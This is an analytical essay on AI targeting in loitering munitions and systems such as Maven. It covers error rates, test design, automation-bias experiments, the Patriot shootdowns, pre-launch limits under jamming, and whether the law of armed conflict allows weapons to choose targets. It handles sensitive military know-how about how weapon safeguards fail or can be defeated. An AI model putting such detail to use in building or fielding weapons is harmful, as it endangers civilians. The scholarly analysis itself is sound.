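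The results are at least two years old. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. It also reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, but gives no error rate for the software or those strikes. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Maven, told NPR (2026) that the claim that Maven's errors can be controlled needs continual testing.

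Even with up-to-date figures, the comparison would be only partly fair. The analysts examined imagery as their job. A soldier under fire, steering a munition by shaky video, may do much worse than 84%, while fear and fatigue don't affect software. But Maven draws on many sources of data and people check its labels, whereas a munition choosing targets by itself has only its own sensors and nobody to check the result.

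A single accuracy figure doesn't show what kind of errors were made. An analyst who misses one tank in six and software that mistakes one tractor in six for a tank would have the same error rate on those vehicles, but very different effects on civilians. People can also use context to notice that a vehicle identified as a launcher is ploughing a field, or wait if they are unsure.

Munitions that run the same software can also share the same errors. A thousand of them may all mistake one model of tractor for a launcher, while two tired operators will often make different mistakes. The software could therefore have a lower average error rate than the operators and still make far more errors on its worst day than they would on theirs.

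The relevant comparison is between an operator alone, software alone, and an operator who checks the software's suggestions, because these are the arrangements an army could use. The third could outperform the other two if the operator notices the software's mistakes, but its advantage would be smaller if operators trust the software too readily.

### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would use realistic traffic, with civilian vehicles in roughly the proportions found where the army intends to use the weapon. It would report how often the software missed each type of object and what it mistook each type for, counting military and civilian vehicles separately. It would measure these errors at the confidence threshold set for actual use, because average precision combines results from many thresholds that the weapon will never use.

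Separate results for each kind of terrain, weather, concealment and deception would be more useful than one average. Van Woerden and colleagues point out that accuracy at a single level of concealment can't show whether a system fails gradually or suddenly. An army could work with software that gets slightly worse as fog thickens, but software that suddenly fails when one more branch covers the vehicle is much harder to use safely.

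Testers could check the ranking by having several officers rank the same scenes without seeing the software's ranking. They could then report how often the software's top target was one that no officer had ranked first, and how much the officers disagreed. They should also include scenes with no lawful target and count how often the weapon attacked anyway. For every attack, they would record the time from ranking to impact and whether anything changed near the target during that time.

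Confidence scores need to be checked against the results in each condition, especially for the objects ranked first, because those scores are the most likely to be inflated. Human operators should see the same scenes with the same time limit, with and without the software's help.

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks a civilian object in no more than one scene in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 varied scenes with no such mistake. Most of these would have to be recordings or simulations, with enough live flights to check that the simulations are realistic. After a software update, the old results would apply only if testers could show that the update had not affected recognition or ranking.

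*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) calls for detailed public reports on what autonomous weapons can do, where armies deploy them and with what outcomes. Bode and Watts want states to release more technical detail about human control of loitering munitions, including how operators are trained. Armies can reasonably object to publishing everything, because an enemy could use a table of error rates by condition to learn when the weapon fails. Armies could give the full results to independent evaluators and publish the number of trials, the share that involved civilian objects and the rate of wrongful attacks.

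## How much judgement remains when people set the priorities in advance?

Even a weapon that passed such tests could attack a vehicle that nobody had looked at. People would still have made decisions that led to the attack, some of them years earlier. According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), philosophers usually hold people morally responsible only if they understood the situation well enough and helped to cause the outcome. These conditions are also a useful test of judgement, because a person must know something about a target to judge it and must be able to affect the attack for that judgement to make a difference.

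### What people know at each stage

People can influence what a loitering munition attacks when they design its software, plan its mission, supervise its flight or abort its attack.

Designers write the target profiles and the scoring rule, which apply to every munition that runs the software. They have months to do this, and they can consult officers and lawyers and test the results. But they don't know where an army will use the weapon. They may have good general reasons for ranking launchers above tanks, yet they can't know when an abandoned launcher will be beside a clinic while a tank fires on a platoon.

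The mission planner, often a commander, chooses the area, the hours, the permitted types of target and their order of priority. The planner knows the purpose of the operation, where friendly troops are and what intelligence reports say about civilians nearby. For example, the planner might exclude a village on market day or rank bridge-laying vehicles first.

A person who sets the priorities in advance can't know which vehicles will be there when the munition arrives. In an article on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts write that the precise target is unclear at launch. They report that current anti-personnel loitering munitions can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. Without a tighter limit on where it may attack, a munition with a 50 km range could attack anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, compared with about 79 for one with a 5 km range.

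The planner's knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose an event that would change the planner's mind, such as an ambulance stopping beside the tank, happens at random about once every two hours. The chance of at least one such event is about 8% after ten minutes, 22% after half an hour and 63% after two hours. The rate is invented, and it would be higher on a busy road and much lower on an empty stretch of front line.

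An operator who supervises the flight can see the road as it is now, including a tank crew climbing out with their hands up. But one camera shows only part of the scene. The operator may not know why the planner chose the order of priority, or why the software scored one vehicle above another.

Just before impact, the operator has the closest view of the target but the least time to act. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts writes that operators of the American Switchblade must approve a strike and can "wave off" the munition if a civilian appears. They still can't see who is inside a vehicle or behind a wall. Aborting also stops the attack but doesn't choose a better target.

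People therefore learn the most about the target when they have the least time to act on what they learn. They also need a working communications link to supervise or abort the attack. Without one, the attack depends on what designers and planners decided before anyone had seen the target.

### Why deciding in advance might be enough

A planner's decision can be more careful than an operator's. A commander who has studied a valley, confirmed that civilians have left and allowed attacks on launchers there for 20 minutes has probably thought harder than a frightened soldier steering a drone by video. According to Watts, the United States has argued in UN talks that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians and help carry out a commander's intent. Armies have also long accepted attacks on targets nobody can see, since artillery officers often fire at a place rather than a particular vehicle.

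Bode and Watts reply that wide search areas and long flights separate a person's deliberate judgement from the use of force. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of the order, at a place the officer chose, whereas a loitering munition may attack two hours later, several kilometres from anything the commander had in mind. The comparison with artillery is fair for the 20-minute flight in the valley, but much less so for a flight that lasts an afternoon over a main road.

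Jamming is a more practical reason to decide in advance. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert describes a drone that an operator guides to the target area, where it searches by itself if it loses contact. He doesn't expect operators to disappear soon, because an error during a 200 km flight could make the drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

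Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Her company works under the same jamming and would benefit from selling autonomy, so her view carries some weight, although manufacturers also have reasons to sound cautious in public. An army can still require human approval under jamming by programming munitions to break off when they lose their link, but it would waste some munitions and miss some targets.

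The case for automating decisions to save time is strongest in defence. Watts notes that British forces have for decades used automated systems against attacks that leave little time to react. If a missile is seconds away, the crew may die while a person compares targets. Delay can also be deadly when a weapon is attacking a tank that is firing on a platoon.

A munition that has been circling for an hour rarely has to choose a target in two seconds. If the operator takes half a minute and a target launcher drives away, the army loses an opportunity, which is usually less serious than being hit by a missile. Fast automated defences have also killed friendly aircrew, as the Patriot missile system did in Iraq in 2003.

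### What a preset order leaves out

A preset order covers only changes that somebody foresaw and the sensors can detect. Suppose the planner ranks a launcher above a tank, but the launcher's crew then abandon it and the tank turns towards a column of refugees. A person watching would probably attack the tank, but the munition would still attack the launcher. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that software of this kind doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

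Planners could add rules, for example that a moving tank outranks a stationary launcher. Extra rules would help with common cases, but each one can also cause mistakes, since "moving tank first" would put even a retreating tank ahead of the launcher. Planners could also send a new order during the flight, but it can't reach a munition that has lost its link. A soldier who has lost radio contact may likewise follow an order that no longer makes sense.

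Supervisors are supposed to handle cases that the rules don't cover, but they may merely confirm what the software proposes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany fighter aircraft, gives an example close to target ranking. If a drone quickly gives a busy pilot a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft. Training may teach people to question such lists, and experiments have begun to test this.

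### Responsibility and dignity

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, lists gaps in accountability among the main issues. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that such gaps exist. He argued that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who didn't control what it did, and pointless to blame the machine.

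Today's munitions have far less freedom than the weapons Sparrow had in mind, but many people contribute to each attack. If a munition destroys the farmer's tractor, the designer can say the planner chose a road with civilian traffic, the planner can say the software misidentified the tractor, and the operator can say the screen showed a launcher.

Faas and colleagues tested how restricting a supervisor's choices affects their sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. For each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, but they didn't hold the system's developer any more responsible.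 The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

The participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. An operator who can only approve or refuse a single target is in much the same position as the participants given one action. Showing two or three ranked candidates might help, although Faas and colleagues warn designers against adding options that aren't a real choice. Participants given one action also made the most accurate decisions, because the simulated AI was always right until the last emergency. An army might therefore find that the display with the best test results also leaves its operators feeling least responsible. However, the experiment involved a delivery drone, and it measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they are.

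Armies can answer part of this objection by naming in advance who is responsible for each decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the overreliance comes from a decision by senior officers, not from operator bias. Naming who is responsible would make a bad procedure easier to trace to its source, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for an unusual error that nobody could reasonably have predicted.

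Some critics would object even if responsibility were clear. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines without morality or mortality should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, anyone who is killed is owed a decision by a human who understands what killing means. *Beyond Killer Robots* likewise notes that critics object to delegating the decision to a machine as well as to the machine's mistakes, so better accuracy wouldn't satisfy them.

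The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to protect themselves. If he is right, insisting on a human decision could mean that more civilians die. Artillery and mines also kill people whom no one has considered individually, and many critics of autonomous weapons accept artillery.

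Heyns's argument is most persuasive when a weapon selects individual people, and has little force when a munition attacks an unattended radar. Ranking vehicles falls between these cases. The software compares objects, but scoring the tank above the launcher also determines which crew is attacked. Evidence about error rates could show whether Arkin's prediction is correct, but someone who thinks the delegation itself is wrong could accept that evidence and still object.

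### Do people check the machine's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

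People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is sometimes correct, so these figures measure willingness to follow advice rather than the number of mistakes. The 16% estimate may also be based on few people, since about three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI background.

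Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. They ran a simulated drone war with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for less than a second each. Every image was marked as containing enemies or civilians, and participants then had to remember how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants decided whether to fire a missile.

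When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the task included a reminder that errors could kill children. Even a version with no face, which only displayed its answer in a text box, changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements.

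Neither study tested soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

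Cadets also took account of how well tested the adviser was, which is roughly what an army would want its operators to do. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human made little difference.

The reason for the cadets' better results is less certain. They were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds compared with 52% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a difference. But the cadets had chosen military careers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the better results.

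They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about four-ninths of these, or 524, should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In many of the supposed rejections, the cadets were probably keeping an answer that was already right.

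The same detail makes the cadets' results look better than they would if only disagreements counted, as in Holbrook's experiments, because someone who had made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice made cadets abandon about 11% of their correct answers and civilians about 35%. The civilian figure is still well below Holbrook's 58% to 67%, perhaps because Holbrook's participants relied on memory and had no way to check.

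If that explanation is right, how much operators defer to the software would depend heavily on what they can see. An operator who has a clear view of a tractor may well overrule software that labels it a launcher, but one who sees only a blurred shape in fog has little evidence against the label and may accept it.

Independent judgement was probably easier in all three experiments than it would be for such an operator. Participants answered before they received any advice, while an operator may see the software's choice first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they receive a recommendation, which an army could do by hiding the ranking until the operator has examined the scene. That would take time, and the operator would need to see every candidate.

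No participant in the experiments had to check a ranking. They did a friend-or-enemy task, which has one right answer, but an operator could agree that all three vehicles are military and still miss that the software has ranked the wrong one first. Kahn and colleagues also couldn't test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gives no warning. Omission is the more worrying error for a supervisor who has to notice an ambulance and stop an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a ranking could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

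### What happened to the Patriot crews

The Patriot is a highly automated American air-defence system that can identify and engage aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, an American crew shot down a British Tornado jet that they had taken for an Iraqi anti-radar missile, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Early in April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen, and in both the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

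Patriot crews were supposed to catch such errors. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with a mistake by the automated system, which crews habitually left on its automatic settings. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Army psychologist Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence branch asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

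Watts describes how air defence operators sometimes lost track of the situation, and of how the system reached its decisions, as they changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. Someone who rarely makes these decisions may not be ready to take over when the system makes a wrong one.

Researchers disagree about when people could have prevented the shootdowns. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to study how an organisation's policies and procedures affect automation bias. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), puts more weight on development. He argues that the Patriot malfunctioned because of a disconnect between Army users and the software contractors, and that a better organisational culture in the Army couldn't have prevented it. If Ding is right, people made the most important mistakes years before the crews operated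 the system, and better supervision would have been a partial remedy at best.

Letting people overrule the machine isn't always safer. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Ding also lists this case among accidents to which choices about software contributed.

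The Patriot evidence comes from real combat, unlike the experiments, but two shootdowns aren't enough to calculate an error rate. The crews also believed a missile was coming towards them, so hesitating could have killed them. Someone supervising a loitering munition over a village can usually wait, and should find it easier to doubt the software. But that person may have only a shaky picture from one camera and a link that could fail at any moment. Long, uneventful flights could cause the same loss of attention, particularly if one person supervises several munitions.

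### Which limits still work without a link?

People can also exercise control by limiting the weapon before launch. Bode and Watts recommend limits on how long and over what area such munitions may operate. They would also ban autonomous attacks in populated areas or on people, and allow them only on objects that are military by nature. These limits differ in how well they survive jamming:

| Limit | If the link fails | Main weakness |
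|---|---|---|
| Area | Still works if the munition knows where it is | Civilians can enter the area |
| Time | Still works | The situation can change within the time allowed |
| Target type | Still works if recognition is accurate | Says nothing about how people are using the object |
| Order of priority | Still applies, but nobody can revise it | Covers only foreseen situations |
| Operator may abort | Fails | Needs a link and an attentive operator |
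| No attack without approval | Still works, because the munition doesn't attack | Makes the munition much less useful under jamming |

A time limit is the most dependable because it needs little more than a clock. It also limits how outdated the planner's information can become. At the rate assumed earlier, a ten-minute limit would reduce the chance of an important unseen change from 63% to 8%. An area limit is less dependable because jamming often affects satellite navigation as well as the control link, and a munition that has drifted may search outside the permitted area. Planners could reduce this danger by requiring the munition to end its mission when it can no longer determine its position reliably.

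However, shorter flights and smaller areas don't by themselves make a wrong choice less likely. On the road with 5 military vehicles for every 95 civilian ones, halving the flight time halves both the correct detections and the false alarms, so about half of the flagged vehicles are still civilian. Since each munition attacks only once, that share matters more than the total number of false alarms. The planner lowers it by choosing a place and time with little civilian traffic, which requires local knowledge.

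Limiting the type of target does more to preserve the planner's judgement. A planner who permits attacks only on tanks has made much of the decision to attack in advance, because tanks have no ordinary civilian use. Permitting attacks on trucks settles very little, since a truck's importance depends on its driver and cargo. Even with tanks, the munition may be unable to recognise a crew that is surrendering.

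Planners also need to predict what the munition will do within its limits. Partly for this reason, Bode and Watts would ban machine learning from targeting functions. That would rule out most modern image recognition, and so many of the munitions that could rank different kinds of vehicle. A less drastic rule would fix the software and the priorities before launch, so that the munition behaves as it did when the planner approved it. A system that keeps learning during a mission, as Scaleout intends, would make the planner's approval harder to rely on.

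An operator cannot abort an attack once the link has failed, so people must decide beforehand whether the munition will then search for a target by itself, continue towards one the operator has already approved, or break off. If it continues, a person has at least seen the target, and the approval may still be sound if impact is ten seconds away, but after ten minutes it is little better than a decision made before launch. If the munition breaks off, nobody is attacked without a current human decision, but an enemy who discovers this setting can defeat the weapon by jamming it. Armies that face heavy jamming would therefore have a strong reason to change the setting.

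## Does the law allow the choice to be left to the weapon?

An army that programs a munition to keep searching after its link fails must still make sure that the munition attacks only lawful targets. Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so lawyers apply the general rules on attacks. Many of these are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

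### The rules on attacks

The rule of distinction limits attacks to combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A tank contributes by its nature, a hotel by its use while troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. The advantage must exist in the circumstances at the time, so a military objective can become a civilian object within a day.

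The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The protocol gives no number or ratio for "excessive".

Article 57 of the protocol also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. According to an ICRC report on proportionality, civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. An attack that kills one civilian and destroys an important launcher may therefore be unlawful if waiting five minutes would have spared the civilian without losing any military advantage.

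*Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* lists 174 ratifications of the protocol, fewer than the Geneva Conventions have. Russia, Ukraine and Sweden have ratified it. The United States, Israel and Turkey, which make many of the weapons described earlier, have not, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as obligatory. The ICRC includes distinction, proportionality and precautions among these rules. Customary law also matters in civil wars such as Libya's, because the protocol mainly covers wars between states. The ICRC's casebook describes the rules on attacks as mostly very similar in both kinds of war. Ratification therefore matters less than it might seem, although a state that has not ratified the protocol can more easily dispute the exact wording of a rule.

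### Why a threat score doesn't make a target lawful

A threat score measures danger, which is not part of the definition of a military objective. The parked bridge-layer poses no danger now but is lawful to attack. A bus may score highly because it is heading for a military base, but its legal status depends on what people are using it for. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike.

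A score based on target value comes closer to the legal test because it reflects military advantage. But people usually set it in advance for a whole type of object, while the law requires an advantage at the time of the attack. Destroying an air-defence launcher at noon may open a route for helicopters due to fly at one o'clock. By three, when the helicopters have returned, the launcher may matter much less, but its preset value will be the same.

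If there is doubt about whether a person, or an object normally used by civilians, is a lawful target, the protocol presumes civilian status. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption. According to Sari, Britain's manual applies it only where there is "substantial doubt". Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. He thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would cause.

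The same software could meet these standards on one road and fail them on another. On the imaginary road with 5 military and 95 civilian vehicles, only 49% of flagged vehicles were military, which just fails Norway's test and falls far short of reasonable certainty. On the evenly mixed road, 95% were military, which would probably satisfy most of the standards.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between these rules, which are relatively indeterminate, and AI's need for clear parameters. Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire below a score of 0.9, but somebody has to decide whether 0.9 is high enough for that weapon, location and type of target.

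### What the duty to verify requires

Sari bases his argument on the first precaution in Article 57, the duty to verify. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to confirm that its target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it.

He argues that the duty attaches to the particular object the weapon will strike. Even if rocket launchers in general are lawful targets, the attacker must verify that the object in view is a launcher and not a lorry. The protocol refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", and earlier drafts also referred to identifying the objective itself. Judges have taken the same approach. In the *Strugar* case, on the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the tribunal's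 appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of area in which attacks took place made them lawful. By the same reasoning, an army could not justify a strike on a tractor by showing that enemy armour was active in the valley.

Sari then divides the duty into four parts, which the launcher beside the wood can illustrate:

1. Gathering information: the attacker finds out what is standing beside the wood and what is going on around it.
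2. Assessing reliability: the attacker considers how good that information is. A clear image from a minute ago is better evidence than a report from last week.
3. Legal characterisation: the attacker applies the definition of a military objective to the facts and checks for any special protection.
4. Individuation: the attacker confirms that the object about to be struck is the one that the other three steps concerned.

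These steps continue after an attacker puts an object on a target list. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing such lists, because a building that housed an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective when the headquarters moves out. In NATO's full targeting cycle, the fourth part ends with positive identification just before the attack.

A commander who sends a munition to find whatever enemy launchers are in an area can gather some information, judge its reliability and decide that such launchers are lawful targets. But at that point nobody has picked out a particular launcher to attack. Sari concludes that the commander can't fully meet the duty to verify targets at launch, and that a person or the weapon must complete it afterwards.

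The law requires only what is feasible, but a commander who chose a weapon that allows no further checks may not have done everything feasible. The military lawyer William Boothby, whom Sari cites, argues that if a crewed mission could fulfil the duty and an autonomous one could not, the attacker should use the crewed mission. The same reasoning would favour a munition with a working video link over one that searches alone.

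### How two weapons would share the duty

To show how people and machines might divide the four parts, Sari compares two simplified weapons. One resembles the Harpy, and the other is based on the SPICE-250 bomb. In standard use, the pilot assigns each SPICE-250 a target, but Sari imagines a more demanding mission in which the weapon searches for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns at unknown positions, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them.

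| Part of the duty | Harpy-like weapon | SPICE-250-like weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of radar signals; the weapon listens for them | People prepare profiles of several target types; the weapon searches with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the certainty required; the weapon tests the match | The same, but the match depends on learned visual features |
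| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon can change its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms a radar and attacks at once | The weapon picks one of several objects and tracks it until impact |

People leave less of the duty to the Harpy-like weapon because it recognises its target by the same hostile radar signal they used to define the category. In Sari's view, recognising the signal requires no separate judgement about what the object is. That seems right for most radars, but only if the signal shows whose radar it is. Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet air-defence systems, so a signal may identify a radar's model more reliably than its owner. The signal also gives no information about the surroundings. A radar may be a lawful target in principle but stand so close to a clinic that striking it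 would be disproportionate.

The second weapon identifies a self-propelled gun indirectly, by visual features that usually go with one, so its legal reliability depends on how well those features distinguish guns from, say, excavators. It also has to keep track of the object it has chosen. If it lost sight of that object and switched to a similar vehicle, it would no longer meet the fourth part of the duty. If the weapon adjusts its own profiles during a mission, it starts to redefine the category that people approved.

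Users can also change how much of the choice they leave to a given weapon. According to Sari, Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a SPICE-250 may attack another object when it can't find its assigned target. A lawyer who reviewed the weapon under one setting would have to review it again if the army changed that setting.

### Must people make the legal judgements?

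The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine, although machines may carry out technical tasks. People don't intervene once an autonomous weapon is active, so they must make that decision beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, and compares this to laying a mine.

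On this view, the commander must ensure before launch that any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the flight, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is only possible if the mission is very limited. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine and so is unlikely to attack a merchant ship by mistake. A weapon that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers use could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The ICRC would regard activating a weapon as an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or did not know what else could trigger it.

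Sari objects that the line between technical tasks and legal judgements is hard to draw. When software compares an image with a profile and tests whether the match is good enough, it is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are parts of the legal duty.

Sari's main objection concerns timing. If only people may verify a target, and they must verify the particular object, then no weapon that selects its own target could ever be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, among others, accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. Sari concludes that the ban on delegation should be dropped. In his view, the protocol assigns the duty to people but doesn't prevent them from using machines to carry it out. He thinks a machine could even perform all four parts if it could verify targets reliably enough and the military benefit of using it outweighed the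 likely harm to civilians.

This objection to the ICRC's position is weaker if the mission is narrow enough. If the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, a judgement about the category covers every object that could trigger a strike, so little remains to verify. No court appears to have decided whether such a judgement counts as verifying "the objectives to be attacked". The argument becomes harder to sustain as the area grows and the traffic becomes more mixed.

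Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, points out that the protocol uses words such as "doubt", which seem to describe human thought. Sari answers that software complies with the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. But this works only if the confidence score reliably measures doubt, and recognition software often becomes miscalibrated in unfamiliar conditions. A weapon could therefore apply its threshold correctly and still attack objects whose status is very uncertain.

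In his view, the duty to do everything feasible also requires people to take part in verifying a target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. An operator with a clear picture, a working link and half an hour of flight time left would therefore usually have to check the target. Delay could justify omitting this check only if the military advantage lost by waiting clearly outweighed the protection the check would add.

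Jamming makes this harder to apply, because human verification may be feasible at launch but impossible 20 minutes later. An army could also make human checks impossible by buying munitions without video links. Sari notes that the lawyer Kimberley Trapp argues states have a duty to develop whatever means of gathering information their resources allow. If she is right, a rich army would find it harder to justify a lack of human checks by citing the limits of equipment it chose to buy.

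The two positions lead to similar results with present technology. Both could allow a Harpy-like weapon to attack enemy radars in an area without civilians. Neither gives much support to a munition that flies over a village and ranks vehicles by itself, since Sari agrees that current AI can't make the judgements proportionality requires. The results would differ if the technology improved, because better software could satisfy his test but not the ICRC's.

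### Can anyone judge proportionality before the target is known?

The proportionality rule requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so someone has to estimate both. Sari argues that this is impossible without knowing what the target is, where it stands and what surrounds it. In his view, the rule doesn't apply until someone or something has chosen a particular target, which for these weapons happens after launch. The ICRC requires the assessment at activation, but acknowledges that uncertainty about where and when the weapon will strike severely limits that assessment.

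A strike that would be unlawful in one place doesn't become lawful because the average harm across all the places the target might be is low. Suppose a munition is equally likely to find a launcher at any of 100 places. A strike would harm nobody at 99 of them, but at the last, beside a school, it would kill 20 people. The expected harm is only 0.2 deaths per strike, which might look acceptable for an important launcher.

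A planner could instead use the worst case, comparing the greatest civilian harm any permitted strike could cause with the smallest military advantage any such strike could bring. If that harm would not be excessive relative to that advantage, no permitted strike would cause excessive harm. This could work for a weapon searching an empty valley for 20 minutes. Over a village, the worst-case harm would usually be far too great, unless the planner can exclude the school from the search area and the weapon can reliably determine its own position.

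Loitering makes it harder to judge proportionality in advance. Sari reports that the lawyer Daniele Amoroso thinks planners can settle proportionality beforehand only for autonomous weapons that carry out pre-planned missions and don't loiter. Makers have also advertised many loitering munitions for use in populated areas, including 18 of the 24 that Bode and Watts catalogued.

Some states assess military advantage over an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. This could help a planner who sends ten munitions to open one route through an air-defence network, because the planner knows the operation's purpose before launch. It doesn't help the planner estimate the civilian harm to weigh against that advantage, because that depends on who is near each strike.

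For assessments that must wait until after launch, Sari gives armies three options:

- The weapon can send what it sees to a person, who makes the assessment. This needs a link and takes time.
- The software can make the assessment itself, which current systems can't do well enough.
- The software can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes the weapon less useful but avoids the need for a difficult judgement.

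Breaking off the attack is the most realistic option for a munition under jamming, but it works only if the software detects civilians, such as a farmer behind a tank. Sari adds that avoiding all danger to civilian objects is harder than avoiding all danger to civilians, because in most villages a target is near a house or shed.

The duty to call off an attack raises a related problem because it applies when something "becomes apparent", such as an ambulance stopping beside the target. If nobody is watching and the software doesn't recognise ambulances, the ambulance doesn't become apparent to anyone and the attack goes ahead.

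### When two targets offer a similar advantage

Article 57(3) applies directly to ranking. If an attacker can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, it must attack the one where the expected danger to civilians and civilian objects is lowest. This rule limits the choice even when each candidate would be a lawful target by itself.

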